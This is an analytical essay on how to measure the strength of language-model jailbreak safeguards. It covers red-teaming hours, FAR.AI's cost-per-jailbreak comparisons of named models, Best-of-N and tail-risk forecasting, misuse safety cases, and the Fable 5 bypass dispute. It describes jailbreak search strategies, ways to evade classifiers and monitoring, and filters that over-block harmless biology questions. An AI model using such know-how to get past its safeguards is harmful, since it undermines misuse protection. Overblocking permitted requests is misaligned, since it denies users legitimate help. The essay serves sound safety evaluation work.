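Testers found no universal jailbreak in the newest system and one in the demonstration system, but the newest system's bound is lower. A filter that breaks on average once every 3,700 hours has a 63% chance of lasting 1,700 hours, so finding no universal jailbreak is weak evidence that the new classifiers are better. Anthropic has stronger evidence from comparing designs. For example, when it let a classifier read each answer together with the question, the number of successful jailbreaks in human red-teaming fell by more than half. It also reports that the final system had the lowest rate of high-risk vulnerabilities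 of any it has tested, at 0.005 per thousand queries. However, that rate is based on a single vulnerability, and its 95% interval runs from about 0.0001 to 0.028.

### Why the rate does not stay constant

All four successes in the public demonstration came in the last two of its seven days, which suggests that the participants were learning. If effort was spread evenly and the success rate per hour was constant, the chance of this is (2/7)^4, or 0.7%. Effort may not have been even, because Anthropic announced cash prizes on the third day. If half of the hours fell in the last two days, the chance rises to 6%. Participants also had to pass eight levels, so few could have finished on the first day however good their methods were.

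A clean record is less reassuring when red-teamers learn as they work. If they share what they learn and the rate of breaks rises in proportion to the hours already spent, the expected number of breaks grows with the square of the hours. Going 3,000 hours without a break is then consistent with up to 33 expected breaks by the time the total reaches 10,000 hours, compared with ten if the rate were constant.

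Attackers also differ in skill, so the number of people matters as well as the number of hours. If one red-teamer in a hundred could break a filter, a group of 183 would have a 16% chance of including nobody who could, and giving such a group more time would not change the result. The 183 people who attacked the prototype averaged about 16 hours each. If each person's work counts as one campaign, the exact upper bound on the share of similar people who would succeed with similar effort is 1.6%. These results provide little information about someone who works on the problem for a month.

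Red-teamers who have read the same forums try many of the same ideas. If each of the 183 had spent the first ten hours on the same well-known tricks, the group would have repeated 1,820 hours of work and done only 1,180 hours of distinct searching. The bound would then be one break per 390 hours instead of one per 1,000.

Some features of a test make breaking the safeguard easier than it would be in real use. In the demonstration, an automated grader told participants whether an answer was detailed enough. A real attacker would have to find out by following the answer's instructions, as Anthropic notes in its announcement. The company also left the classifiers unchanged all week, whereas it could have updated them in response to a real attack. The grader made some mistakes, but Anthropic estimates that rerunning the submissions would have changed the outcome for only 0.26% of them.

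### Expert hours to a universal jailbreak

The UK AI Security Institute has a small team of experts try to break a system and records how long they take. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, the institute's Xander Davies reports that the team broke every system it tested, but that the time it needed for some models rose from ten minutes to seven hours within six months. The talk dates from around the time of the institute's work on GPT-5, so its figures do not cover the models of 2026.

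Davies attributes the gains to engineering work on safeguards. Capability scores accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in models' resistance to jailbreaks (R² = 0.097), so a developer cannot assume that its next model will be harder to break just because it is more capable.

A single time is a very rough measurement. If the team took seven hours once and finds breaks at a constant rate, the 95% interval for its average time is about 2 to 280 hours. Two times can still be informative if they differ enough. If two safeguards were equally strong, the chance that the second would take at least 42 times as long to break as the first (seven hours compared with ten minutes) would be 1 in 43. That is fairly good evidence of improvement if the pair of models was chosen in advance, but weaker if the pair was picked from many because it showed a large gain.

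### The cost of breaking four models

An automated search can compare models on the same terms, with effort measured in money. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) describes such a comparison by FAR.AI, which collected 67 jailbreaking techniques, mostly from public sources. A program assembled 1,000 random combinations of these techniques, and an experienced red-teamer assembled another 500. FAR.AI then tried all the combinations on the models, using requests in five areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber threats.

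To save money, they tested each combination in up to three stages. A combination first had to work on at least four of eight requests in an area, then on half of 24 new ones. They tested only those that passed both stages on the full set of 72 requests, and counted a combination as a universal jailbreak for that area if it worked on at least 75% of them.

The table gives the July 2026 results. The cost ranges leave out biology, where the search found no universal jailbreak for either of the two weaker models.

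| Measure | Grok 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | 63 | 18 | 0 |
| Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert combinations | 385 | 231 | 0 |
| Average spending per jailbreak found at random | $58 | $278 | over $14,000 |
| Expected cost of a first jailbreak, with a cheap first screen | $102–206 | $307–581 | over $14,200 |
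| Expected cost of a first jailbreak, without a screen | $719–954 | $1,900–6,200 | over $14,200 |

*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's own summary, states that Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro "each broke for under $300". This figure is the average cost per jailbreak, calculated by dividing the cost of the whole search by the number of jailbreaks found. An attacker needs only one jailbreak but has to confirm that it works reliably, and many of those found are variations on one idea. When Timm and colleagues account for these factors, the expected cost for Gemini 3.1 Pro is above $300 in every area.

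The choice of measure also changes which area looks weakest. For Grok 4.5, cyber threats have the lowest average spending of any area, at $24, but the highest expected cost of a first jailbreak among the four areas that had one, at $206. The order of the models is more stable. It stayed the same at every setting Timm and colleagues tried in their cost formula, although the dollar amounts changed severalfold.

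The summary wrongly states that $58 was enough to develop an attack on Grok 4.5 that worked in every area tested. In the full report, $58 was the cost of developing a jailbreak that was universal in at least one area, and no combination was universal in biology.

The $14,200 figure for the two stronger models comes from the rule of three. If a search finds no universal jailbreaks, we can be 95% confident that a search of the same size would find at most three on average, so the first should cost at least a third as much as the whole search. The bound applies to the average cost, so a lucky attacker could pay much less. If the average were $14,200 and the rate of discovery were constant, an attacker would have a 7% chance of success within the first $1,000. Timm and colleagues give the same bound wherever they found no universal jailbreak, including for Grok 4.5 in biology, so we cannot use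 it to rank those safeguards.

About 6% of the random combinations were universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 in at least one area, compared with 77% of the expert's combinations. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the shares were about 2% and 46%. A dollar figure based on random search therefore greatly overstates the cost to someone who knows which techniques work.

The true number of jailbreaks may be higher still, because the automated graders missed about 24% of the successes that human reviewers confirmed. But the reviewers judged whether an answer was specific and relevant, and nobody checked whether its technical content was correct.

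All of these attacks were fixed in advance. Timm and colleagues left out methods that adjust to the target's replies, which would have cost too much to run at this scale. They note, however, that such methods can be especially effective against the most robust models. The $14,200 figure therefore can't be used to estimate the cost of an adaptive attack on Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

Effort may soon become part of a common rating for jailbreaks. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* describes a draft by the Frontier Model Forum, a body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. The draft scores a jailbreak from zero to three on each of four criteria: how easy it is to discover, how easy it is to use, how much capability it gives an attacker and how many kinds of task it works for. The forum is taking comments until 21 December and advises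 against relying on the ratings before then.

### From a hundred attempts to a thousand

The simplest measure of effort is the number of attempts. Testers can make perhaps a hundred attempts at each request, whereas an attacker with a script can make thousands, so researchers have looked for ways to extrapolate from the smaller number.

Let θ be the probability that one attempt succeeds against a particular target, such as one harmful request. If θ is the same for every target, the share of targets still unbroken after N attempts is (1 − θ)^N, which soon becomes tiny. In practice some targets are much harder than others. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, assume that θ varies across targets according to a Beta(α, β) distribution. For large N, the share still unbroken is then approximately

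Γ(α + β) / Γ(β) × N^(−α)

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. The share falls slowly because the easy targets break first, and those that remain are the ones on which an attempt rarely works.

The table compares two sets of targets, both with an average success rate of 10% per attempt. Every target in the first set has that rate, while the rates in the second set follow a Beta(0.5, 4.5) distribution.

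| Attempts | Unbroken, same rate everywhere | Unbroken, rates vary |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 90% |
| 10 | 35% | 55% |
| 100 | 0.003% | 20% |
| 1,000 | practically none | 6.5% |
| 10,000 | practically none | 2.1% |

Two-thirds of the 20% of targets that survived a hundred attempts would break within a thousand, but a tester who stopped at a hundred might conclude that they were safe. A tester who assumed that all targets break at the same rate would expect a hundred attempts to break every one. Attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 in Gray Swan's benchmark followed a similar pattern. Their success rate was 63% within a hundred attempts, and it would reach about 80% within a thousand if the same kind of curve continued.

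Feng and colleagues tested their method on 159 harmful requests, using all twelve combinations of three attack programs, two models and two automated graders. They fitted the distribution to 100 attempts per request, predicted the share of requests that would break within 1,000 attempts, and compared this with the measured share. The predictions were off by 1.66 percentage points on average. A simpler method, which treats each request's observed success rate as its true rate, was off by 12.04 points, largely because it assumes that a request with no successes in 100 attempts will never break.

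The remaining errors are mostly in the dangerous direction, since the method predicted fewer breaks than occurred in nine of the twelve combinations. The largest error was about six percentage points, between a predicted rate of 82.5% and a measured rate of 88.6%. Errors also look larger when measured by the share of requests that remain unbroken. In one combination, the method predicted that 0.29% would remain unbroken, but only 0.03% did.

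The number of attempts can change which attack looks stronger. Against GPT-4.1-mini, a program that randomly alters letters and capitalization did worse than a trained attack model on a single attempt, but had overtaken it by the fifteenth. A developer who ranks attacks by their success on a single attempt could therefore prepare for the wrong attack.

Feng and colleagues acknowledge that the fitted curve applies only to the attack program, model, grader and requests that produced it. A new strategy gives every target a new θ. In the table's example, 20% of the targets remain unbroken after 100 attempts, and the curve predicts that 900 more attempts will reduce this to 6.5%. If the attacker then finds a method that works half the time on any target, the next attempt will break about half of the remaining targets.

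The beta distribution also assumes that no target is immune. If a given attack could never succeed on some targets, the true curve would level off while the fitted one kept falling. A hundred attempts would seldom be enough to distinguish an immune target from a very hard one.

### Forecasting rare outputs

A related problem arises when prompts vary, because a developer may test a thousand prompts without trouble and then release a model that receives billions. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) tried to predict how bad the worst prompt in a much larger sample would be.

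For each test prompt, Jones and colleagues measured the probability that the model would produce a particular harmful output. Most were very small, but they still showed how close each prompt came to succeeding, which a plain pass would have hidden. They then converted each of the ten highest probabilities, p, into a score, −log(−log p). Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample, suggests that the highest scores should rise in a straight line with the logarithm of the number of prompts. They fitted this line and extended it to larger samples.

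To check the forecasts, they had a model write 100,000 prompts for each of 19 dangerous chemicals and biological substances. They made forecasts from up to 1,000 of these prompts and compared the forecasts with the results on up to 90,000 others. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the results on 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the settings for this test, 72% were.

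The forecasts were off by 1.7 powers of ten on average, or a factor of about 50. If that average covers the same forecasts as the 72%, the remaining 28% must have been off by a factor of more than 3,000 on average. About a third of all forecasts were too low, compared with 72% of those from a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores.

Jones and colleagues also forecast the chance that at least one of many prompts succeeds when the model answers each once. This chance can be high even if each prompt is unlikely to succeed, because small chances add up. Forecasts based on 1,000 prompts were off by a factor of about 20 on average.

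Most of these tests used the probability of one exact sentence or keyword, which is quick to compute. In a smaller and more realistic test, the researchers sampled whole answers and checked them for a substance-specific keyword. The method correctly predicted in 75% of cases whether the worst prompt would succeed more than half the time.

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) applies the same idea to 7,725 queries, from 309 originals with 25 paraphrases each. Estimates from 30% of the queries reliably approximated the worst-case risk on the other 70%. This was an easier test because the second group was only a little more than twice as large as the first. It was easier still if paraphrases of the same question appeared in both groups.

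Jones and colleagues assume that future prompts come from the same distribution as the tested ones, and they describe the adversaries in their experiments as non-adaptive. They note that real attackers may change their prompts in response to the model, and leave that case to later work. A developer can learn from their forecasts that a known kind of attack will eventually succeed if enough people try it. But a favourable forecast does not show how successful a new kind of attack could be, because the new prompts' scores may be unrelated to the highest scores among the old ones.

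### From effort to estimated risk

A developer who knows that a break takes 50 hours must still decide whether that is enough. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum et al., 2025) shows how to turn hours into an estimate of harm. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risk is below a stated level. The one in the paper concerns a hypothetical AI assistant that could help a novice, meaning someone with little relevant experience and less than $30,000, cause large-scale harm.

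The developer asks experts to write a representative set of harmful requests. Red-teamers then try to get these requests answered, and the developer plots how many each person has completed against the time spent evading the safeguards. Banning accounts would interrupt the test, so the developer instead tells red-teamers when they would have lost an account and adds the time needed to get a new one, which a separate team measures, to their totals.

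The next step is to combine these curves with a model of the attackers. Let Q be the number of requests a novice would make per day without safeguards, and E(r) the extra time needed to get r requests past them. Clymer and colleagues assume that safeguards delay a novice's progress but do not otherwise change it:

p_post(r/Q + E(r)) = p_pre(r/Q)

Here p_pre(t) is the probability that an attempt succeeds after t days with an unprotected assistant, and p_post(t) is the same probability with safeguards.

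For example, a novice who makes ten requests a day might reach a 10% chance of success after 200 requests, or 20 days. If evading the safeguards for those 200 requests takes another 60 days, the novice needs 80 days to reach the same chance. Suppose there are 20 attempts a year, half of the novices would persist for 20 days, and 7% would persist for 80. Leaving out any successes by novices who quit sooner, the expected number of successful attacks a year is 20 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 1 without safeguards and 20 × 0.07 × 0.1 = 0.14 with them. The developer multiplies the expected number of attacks by the expected damage per attack and subtracts the risk that would exist if the assistant had never been released.

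The calculation shows why the same number of hours can be enough protection against one kind of harm and useless against another. Sixty extra days would deter most people from a project that otherwise takes 20 days, but one extra hour would hardly matter. The result depends heavily on how long attackers are willing to persist, which the developer has to estimate from expert judgement because red-teaming provides no evidence about it.

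A published universal jailbreak would reduce E(r) to almost nothing, and the expected number of attacks in the example would return to one a year. Clymer and colleagues therefore also have the developer keep red-teaming after release, pay for reports of jailbreaks and watch for them online. If the estimated risk is on course to exceed the permitted level, the developer has a month to strengthen the safeguards or restrict access.

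In a simulation where all safeguards suddenly stopped working, the risk took three months to cross the threshold under the example settings, because novices still needed time to complete their attempts. Under those settings, a month is enough time to respond. The simulation assumes that the jailbreak does not change how many people try. If publicity doubled the number of attempts, the risk would eventually double and cross the threshold sooner.

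Clymer and colleagues call their model a toy with highly uncertain parameters and say that some of its assumptions are false, though a developer can choose cautious values. They also accept that the argument is hard to make when an attacker needs only a few requests or only days to cause serious harm, because the harm could occur before the developer responds.

FAR.AI's results show how hard it would be to support such a case with evidence. A novice with $30,000 and tools like FAR.AI's could afford a search costing $14,200 on average, so finding no universal jailbreak in FAR.AI's test would not show that one is beyond the novice's means. The novice could also switch to a model that costs a few hundred dollars to break. Stronger safeguards on one assistant would then reduce the total number of attacks by less than the calculation for that assistant suggests.

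## What a test record is worth after the safeguard is repaired

When testers find a way past a safeguard, the developer usually repairs it, so most of the test record then describes a version that no longer exists. Engineers who test machines have a standard way to use such a record. They measure how quickly failures become rarer as they fix the causes, and project the trend forward.

### Projecting a falling failure rate

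In the 1960s Duane, an engineer at General Electric, noticed that failures of new machines followed a simple curve while engineers kept fixing the faults that testing exposed. After t hours of testing, the total number of failures was roughly

N(t) = c × t^β

where c and β are constants for the machine and its test programme. If β is 1, failures keep arriving at the same rate. If it is below 1, they become rarer. In the 1970s Crow, who worked at the US Army Materiel Systems Analysis Activity (AMSAA), turned the curve into a statistical model, now called Crow-AMSAA. In his model failures occur at random, at a rate that after t hours has reached β × N(t) / t.

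Suppose c is 1 and β is 0.5. The machine fails 10 times in the first 100 hours and 30 times in the first 900. It averages one failure per 30 hours over those 900 hours, but by the end the rate has fallen to one per 60. If the trend continues, the rate will reach one per 120 hours after a total of 3,600 hours of testing and 30 more failures.

The projection needs enough failures to fit a curve. Crow's estimate of β is the number of failures divided by the sum of ln(T/tᵢ), where T is the length of the test and tᵢ is the time of each failure, so β can't be estimated if there are no failures. If four failures give an estimate of 0.5, the 90% interval runs from 0.17 to 0.97, which covers very fast improvement to almost none.

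It also assumes that fixes remove failures faster than they introduce new ones, and that the environment stays the same, so that future hours of use resemble past hours of testing. Attackers violate the second assumption. In Anthropic's week-long public demonstration, all four successes came in the last two days. If effort was evenly spread, Crow's formula gives a β of about 3 or higher, which would fit a machine that is wearing out fast. But the classifiers had not changed, so the rising rate came from the participants.

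An attacker who looks for a way around each fix can keep the failure rate from falling. In the example, suppose the attacker needs 20 hours on average to modify a blocked attack until it works again. Over the next 2,700 hours, this attacker breaks the safeguard about 135 times, compared with the projected 30. Each fix blocks the attack that prompted it, but the failure rate stays at one per 20 hours.

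### Does finding flaws make a system safer?

Large programs improve slowly even without an attacker. Suppose random testing exposes a flaw at a rate of r per hour, and engineers fix it as soon as it appears. The flaw survives t hours of testing with probability e^(−rt), so its expected contribution to the failure rate is r × e^(−rt). This contribution is largest, at about 0.37/t, when r equals 1/t. A program that started with 1,000 flaws could therefore still fail about once every 27 hours after 10,000 hours of testing.

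In a 1999 report on Murphy's law and the limits of software reliability, Brady, Anderson and Ball used methods from statistical physics to explain why the failure rate of large systems tends to fall in proportion to 1/t, where t is the time spent testing. This is much slower than if all flaws were equally easy to find. By this rule, a developer who wants a system to run for 10,000 hours between failures has to test it for on the order of 10,000 hours.

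The 1/t rule applies only when use resembles the testing, so it does not cover an attacker who finds one rare flaw and keeps exploiting it.

In 2005 the security researcher Eric Rescorla asked whether finding security holes was a good idea. Repairing a flaw prevents harm only if an attacker would otherwise have found the same flaw. If a program has a great many flaws, repairing a few achieves little, and publishing a repair alerts attackers to a hole that many users have yet to patch. Rescorla examined public records of flaws in several operating systems and could not rule out that people kept finding them at a constant rate, as they would if repairs barely reduced the number of flaws left.

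Ozment replied in the same year that different people do find the same flaws independently, so a repair can remove a flaw that an attacker would have used. In 2006 he and Schechter studied seven and a half years of OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers pay unusual attention to security. They found strong evidence that reports of flaws in its oldest code were slowly becoming less frequent. The median lifetime of those flaws was at least 2.6 years.

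Rescorla's concern about late patches is much weaker for a filter on an AI model that runs on its developer's own servers, because the developer can update the filter for everyone at once. But it is an open question whether the supply of flaws in such filters shrinks. OpenBSD's oldest code mostly stayed the same while people searched it, whereas AI companies replace both the model and its filters every few months, which can add new flaws as fast as testers remove old ones.

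### Claude Fable 5 before its release

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 went through several such changes in its first two months. Before the release, the company, the US government, the UK AI Security Institute and private organisations together spent thousands of hours trying to get past its safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, none of them found a universal jailbreak for cybersecurity. This result puts an upper limit on how often similar testers would find one in that version of the safeguards.

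It placed no such limit on narrow jailbreaks, which unlock one kind of behaviour. Anthropic had said at launch that it expected people to find some, and had chosen a design that would make them less harmful. The classifiers deliberately block many requests that are probably harmless, which creates what Anthropic calls a "safety margin". An attacker who gets slightly past the filter reaches only this margin, where the answers are of little use for an attack. Anthropic made the margin much wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

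A bypass that stays within the margin resembles a near miss in a missile test, because it shows the defender where the safeguard is weak before anyone has done serious harm. But how far the same bypass would reach depends on the width of the margin, which the developer can change.

### Two readings of the directive

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5, along with Mythos 5, a version of the same model that had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of trusted partners. On 12 June the US government barred foreign nationals, inside or outside the country, from using either model. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it shut both models down for everyone.

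The directive followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had got Fable 5 to identify software flaws that its safeguards should have kept it from looking for. In one case, Fable 5 also produced code showing how to exploit the flaw.

Most of what outsiders know about the government's reasoning comes from unnamed sources. In Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), sources say the report showed how to reach parts of the Mythos model that posed a threat to national security. At least five other companies also called officials about the model. One official told Axios that other companies' models did not pose the same threat because they did not exceed the level Mythos had set. Another source said the government would not have acted if Anthropic had fixed the problem or paused access instead of dismissing the problem as isolated. Amazon did not confirm the tests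 or explain its concerns. It told the press that governments often ask its advice on security risks and that it does not share the details.

Anthropic held that the bypass was narrow and exposed no capability unique to its model. It later tested this claim by giving the same tasks to other models, and published the results in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Several less capable models could find the same flaws, and every model it tried, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration.

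Katie Moussouris, a security expert whom Anthropic had shown the report, took a similar view in the Washington Examiner's *Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses* (2026). She said the researchers had used only flaws that were already public or they had planted themselves, and that defenders need AI models to do this kind of work. More than 100 security professionals and executives signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls, according to The Decoder's *The US government may be asking Anthropic the impossible*.

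Anthropic's comparison is good evidence that the results in the report were unremarkable, since less capable models could find the same flaws. It is weaker evidence about what the bypass could have done, because finding such easy flaws doesn't show whether the bypass would have let Fable 5 find harder ones. Testing that would take a set of flaws that the unprotected Mythos model can find and other models can't.

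The two sides were also counting different events. The safeguard still had a clean record on 12 June if a failure means a universal jailbreak, but it failed within three days of release if a failure means any bypass that gets forbidden work out of the underlying model. The thousands of hours of testing are compatible with both counts because they concerned universal jailbreaks. Anthropic argued that recalling a model over a narrow bypass would, as a general rule, stop nearly all releases by every developer. That argument is about which failures should matter, which no one can settle from a test record.

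### What a 99% block rate measures

Anthropic trained a new classifier on the behaviour described in the report. It blocks the technique in over 99% of cases, and the company says what gets through isn't detailed enough to help an attacker. The classifier also flags more harmless requests during ordinary programming. Moussouris had predicted this kind of drawback, saying nobody could stop the technique without making the model worse at finding bugs and testing patches. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

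The 99% is a block rate for one known technique. Reliability against the next attack depends on which technique the attacker uses, and an attacker who knows about the repair has little reason to use the old one. If only one attacker in ten still used it, the block rate would be unknown for nine-tenths of the attacks. The 99% may also be inflated, like a score on a reused test set, because the classifier was trained to stop the kind of attack used in the test. Google DeepMind saw the same problem with Gemini 2.5, which resisted most of the old attack texts but not the best new one.

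The kind of repair determines how much of the older test record still applies. If a developer adds a second filter and leaves the first in place, every request that the first one blocked stays blocked, so the old clean tests still count. If the developer retrains the filter, its decision on any request can change, and some attacks that used to fail may now work. Replaying the old attacks will expose many of these, but it will miss attacks that begin with an approach the red-teamers abandoned because the old filter stopped it.

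Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) shows how a company can try to relate a new version of a safeguard to one it has already tested. The classifiers that Anthropic was about to release in May 2025 were smaller than those that people had attacked for thousands of hours, and were meant to block fewer harmless requests. The company warned that they might therefore be less robust. It replayed successful attacks from tests of an early system against both versions. The long-tested classifiers blocked 93.1% of the attacks and the new ones blocked 98.3%. The new version was therefore unlikely to be worse against familiar attacks, but nobody had yet spent thousands of hours looking for new attacks on it.

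For Fable 5, the best evidence on the repaired version comes from tests after the repair. Anthropic reports that CAISI tested both the old and the new safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong, but Anthropic doesn't say how many hours the testing took or how often attacks succeeded. As of 30 June, the company still knew of no universal jailbreak and considered all the jailbreaks reported so far minor. FAR.AI's outside search, published on 29 July, also found no universal jailbreak.

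### Loosening the biology filter

Nine days later Anthropic changed the safeguards again, making them less strict. Fable 5 had launched with almost all biology questions blocked, including everyday ones about symptoms and lab results. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes how the company rewrote the rules for what the classifier should block, consulted experts, produced new training data and retrained the classifier. In Anthropic's tests, the update cut the number of biology requests sent to a less capable model by about 85%.

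This change makes the earlier biology tests much less informative. Before August, the filter blocked nearly anything biological, but now an attacker only has to make a request look like one of the many it allows. Anthropic notes that sophisticated attackers know how to make dangerous work look like ordinary research. FAR.AI's clean result in biology also applies to the stricter filter, because the search ended before the change.

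Anthropic says it verified that the new classifier would "still generally trigger" on harmful requests and on research with both good and bad uses. It published no attack success rate for the new version, so outsiders know how many more requests get through but not how much easier the filter is to fool. The change may still have been justified, because blocking a doctor's routine questions is a real drawback, and a more precise classifier can in principle allow them without letting more attacks through. Finding out whether this one does would require testing it with new attacks.

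An update can change what a user receives after a request is blocked. When Anthropic redeployed the model in July, requests that the new cybersecurity classifier blocked went to Claude Opus 4.8. By August, blocked biology requests went to the newer Opus 5. A test that counts only how often a classifier triggers would miss any such change.

Anthropic loosened other safeguards with Fable 5.1 in September. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that a tracker run by Gray Swan includes results for a later version, Fable 5.2. The tracker also found that AI models' safeguards against chemical and biological misuse weaken under sustained pressure, but the article gives no figure for how Fable 5.2's safeguards hold up under such pressure.

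### How fast repair can work

If every filter is eventually broken, protection depends partly on how quickly the filter can be repaired. Anthropic measured the effect of a quick repair in its 2025 report, using about 16,000 prompts from the red-teaming of its prototype. It divided the prompts by date into an earlier and a later half, had a language model write variations on the earlier attacks, and trained a new classifier on the results. The success rate of the later attacks fell from 11% to 0.53%, while false alarms on a set of advanced biology questions rose from 17.9% to 21.5%. Training took 30 to 40 minutes and evaluation took one to two hours, although deploying a new classifier could take days.

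Splitting the data by date is a better test than replaying the attacks used for training, because it shows that the repair also works against some attacks that came later. But the red-teamers wrote those later attacks against the old classifier and had no chance to adapt them to the repaired one. The 0.53% is therefore a success rate for attacks that weren't designed to beat the repair. Anthropic accepts that some future methods will get around such repairs entirely.

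A simple model shows how much quick detection and repair can help against attackers who adapt. Let R be the number of days it takes to notice and repair a break, and B the number of days from the repair to the next break. The safeguard is open for R / (R + B) of the time.

| Days to notice and repair | Days until the next break | Share of time open |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45 | 10% |
| 5 | 20 | 20% |
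| 5 | 5 | 50% |
| 1 | 5 | 17% |

In 2025 Anthropic expected an effective universal jailbreak for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons to be publicly available on at most 10% to 20% of days. This matches the first two rows, but it is the company's judgement rather than a measurement. If attackers start getting around each repair within five days, the company can keep the share of days with a jailbreak available near 17% only by repairing the safeguard within a day.

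Whether 10% or 20% is low enough depends on how long an attacker needs the model. Anthropic assumes building such a weapon takes dozens of questions over weeks or months, so repeated repairs would keep interrupting the work. Repairs would do much less to stop someone who prepares all the questions in advance and asks them on the first day a jailbreak works. Anthropic says its protection is weaker where a little help is enough. The calculation also leaves out jailbreaks that people find but don't disclose, which work until the company notices them.

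### Layers and monitoring

Anthropic calls its approach "defense in depth". It trains the model to refuse dangerous requests, uses classifiers to check requests and answers, and runs slower programs that search past conversations for signs of misuse. For Fable 5, it also keeps customer data for 30 days to study jailbreaks, which it says hurts it with customers.

An attack's chance of getting past two layers is its chance of passing the first multiplied by its chance of passing the second, given that it passed the first. If each layer misses 10% of attacks and their mistakes are unrelated, 1% of attacks get past both, but if the second layer misses half of what gets past the first, 5% do. An attacker who tests against both layers together will look for inputs that get past both, so multiplying two separately measured miss rates usually makes the combination look too strong.

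Monitoring works differently because it can end an attack that has already started. Suppose each harmful answer has a 5% chance of leading the company to close the account. An attacker who needs one answer has a 95% chance of getting it undetected, while one who needs 40 has only a 13% chance of getting them all undetected. This assumes that the chance of detection is independent for each answer. If the jailbreak also hides the conversation from the monitoring program, later answers add little risk.

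Monitoring can also stay useful after a repair, since it does not depend on knowing the next technique in advance. Its reliability is harder to test, because a company cannot count the misuse it fails to detect. In 2025, Anthropic planned to run its monitoring on the accounts of people paid to break the filters, where it knows who the attackers are.

### Paying for reports

Those people take part in a bounty programme, in which a company pays outsiders to report weaknesses. In 2025 Anthropic offered between $1,500 and $26,000 for a universal jailbreak in the weapons areas. The four people who answered all the questions in its public demonstration had needed an estimated 50 hours on average, and at least 33. The company calculated that the top reward would come to $520 an hour at that average.

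That rate applies only to people who succeed. Four rewards of $26,000, spread over the roughly 3,700 hours that all participants spent, would have come to about $28 an hour. A skilled person who can't be sure of success might find other work more attractive, or sell the jailbreak to someone else. Anthropic said it would watch for black-market sales and a shortage of active red-teamers, either of which would suggest that the rewards are too low.

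Like any clean record, a bounty programme with no successful reports is hard to interpret unless the company knows how many hours people spent testing. People who find a flaw may also have trouble getting a company to act. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, Gleave writes that companies listen to FAR.AI, which he leads, but dispute how serious its findings are, set their own timetable for repairs and don't guarantee that they will act. He says OpenAI and Anthropic are the only leading developers with any concrete way to report a jailbreak.

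### Rating how serious a jailbreak is

The dispute over Fable 5 led Anthropic to propose a common scale. Its July 2026 draft rates cybersecurity jailbreaks from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic adds up scores on four criteria similar to those in the Frontier Model Forum's later draft. Reviewers may raise the resulting level if they think it understates the danger, but may not lower it.

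Kumari reports in *Explained* that the forum had published version 1.0 of its framework by early November. Tom's Hardware calls the framework and Anthropic's draft strikingly similar. Both give the most weight to capability gain, meaning what a jailbreak lets the attacker do that other available tools would not. Anthropic's draft gives a jailbreak with no capability gain the lowest rating, whatever its other scores.

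By that rule, the bypass in the Amazon report would probably rate CJS-0, since Anthropic found that weaker models could do the same work. The scale therefore incorporates Anthropic's position on which failures matter. It would not have settled the factual dispute, because reviewers would still have had to decide whether to score what the researchers had shown or what the same technique might do with harder targets.

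The capability gain from a jailbreak also depends on the date. Anthropic gives the example of a jailbreak that lets a model find Log4Shell, a serious software flaw that became public in December 2021. The jailbreak would have scored highly then, but every scanner now detects the flaw, so the gain is zero. Rating jailbreaks this way makes sense for deciding which report to deal with first, but it is a poor way to measure whether a safeguard is improving. The number of jailbreaks rated serious can fall from one year to the next just because rival models have become more capable.

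A rating describes a jailbreak that someone has already found. To estimate how soon the next serious one will appear, a developer needs to record the ratings along with the hours people spent searching and the version of the safeguard they attacked.
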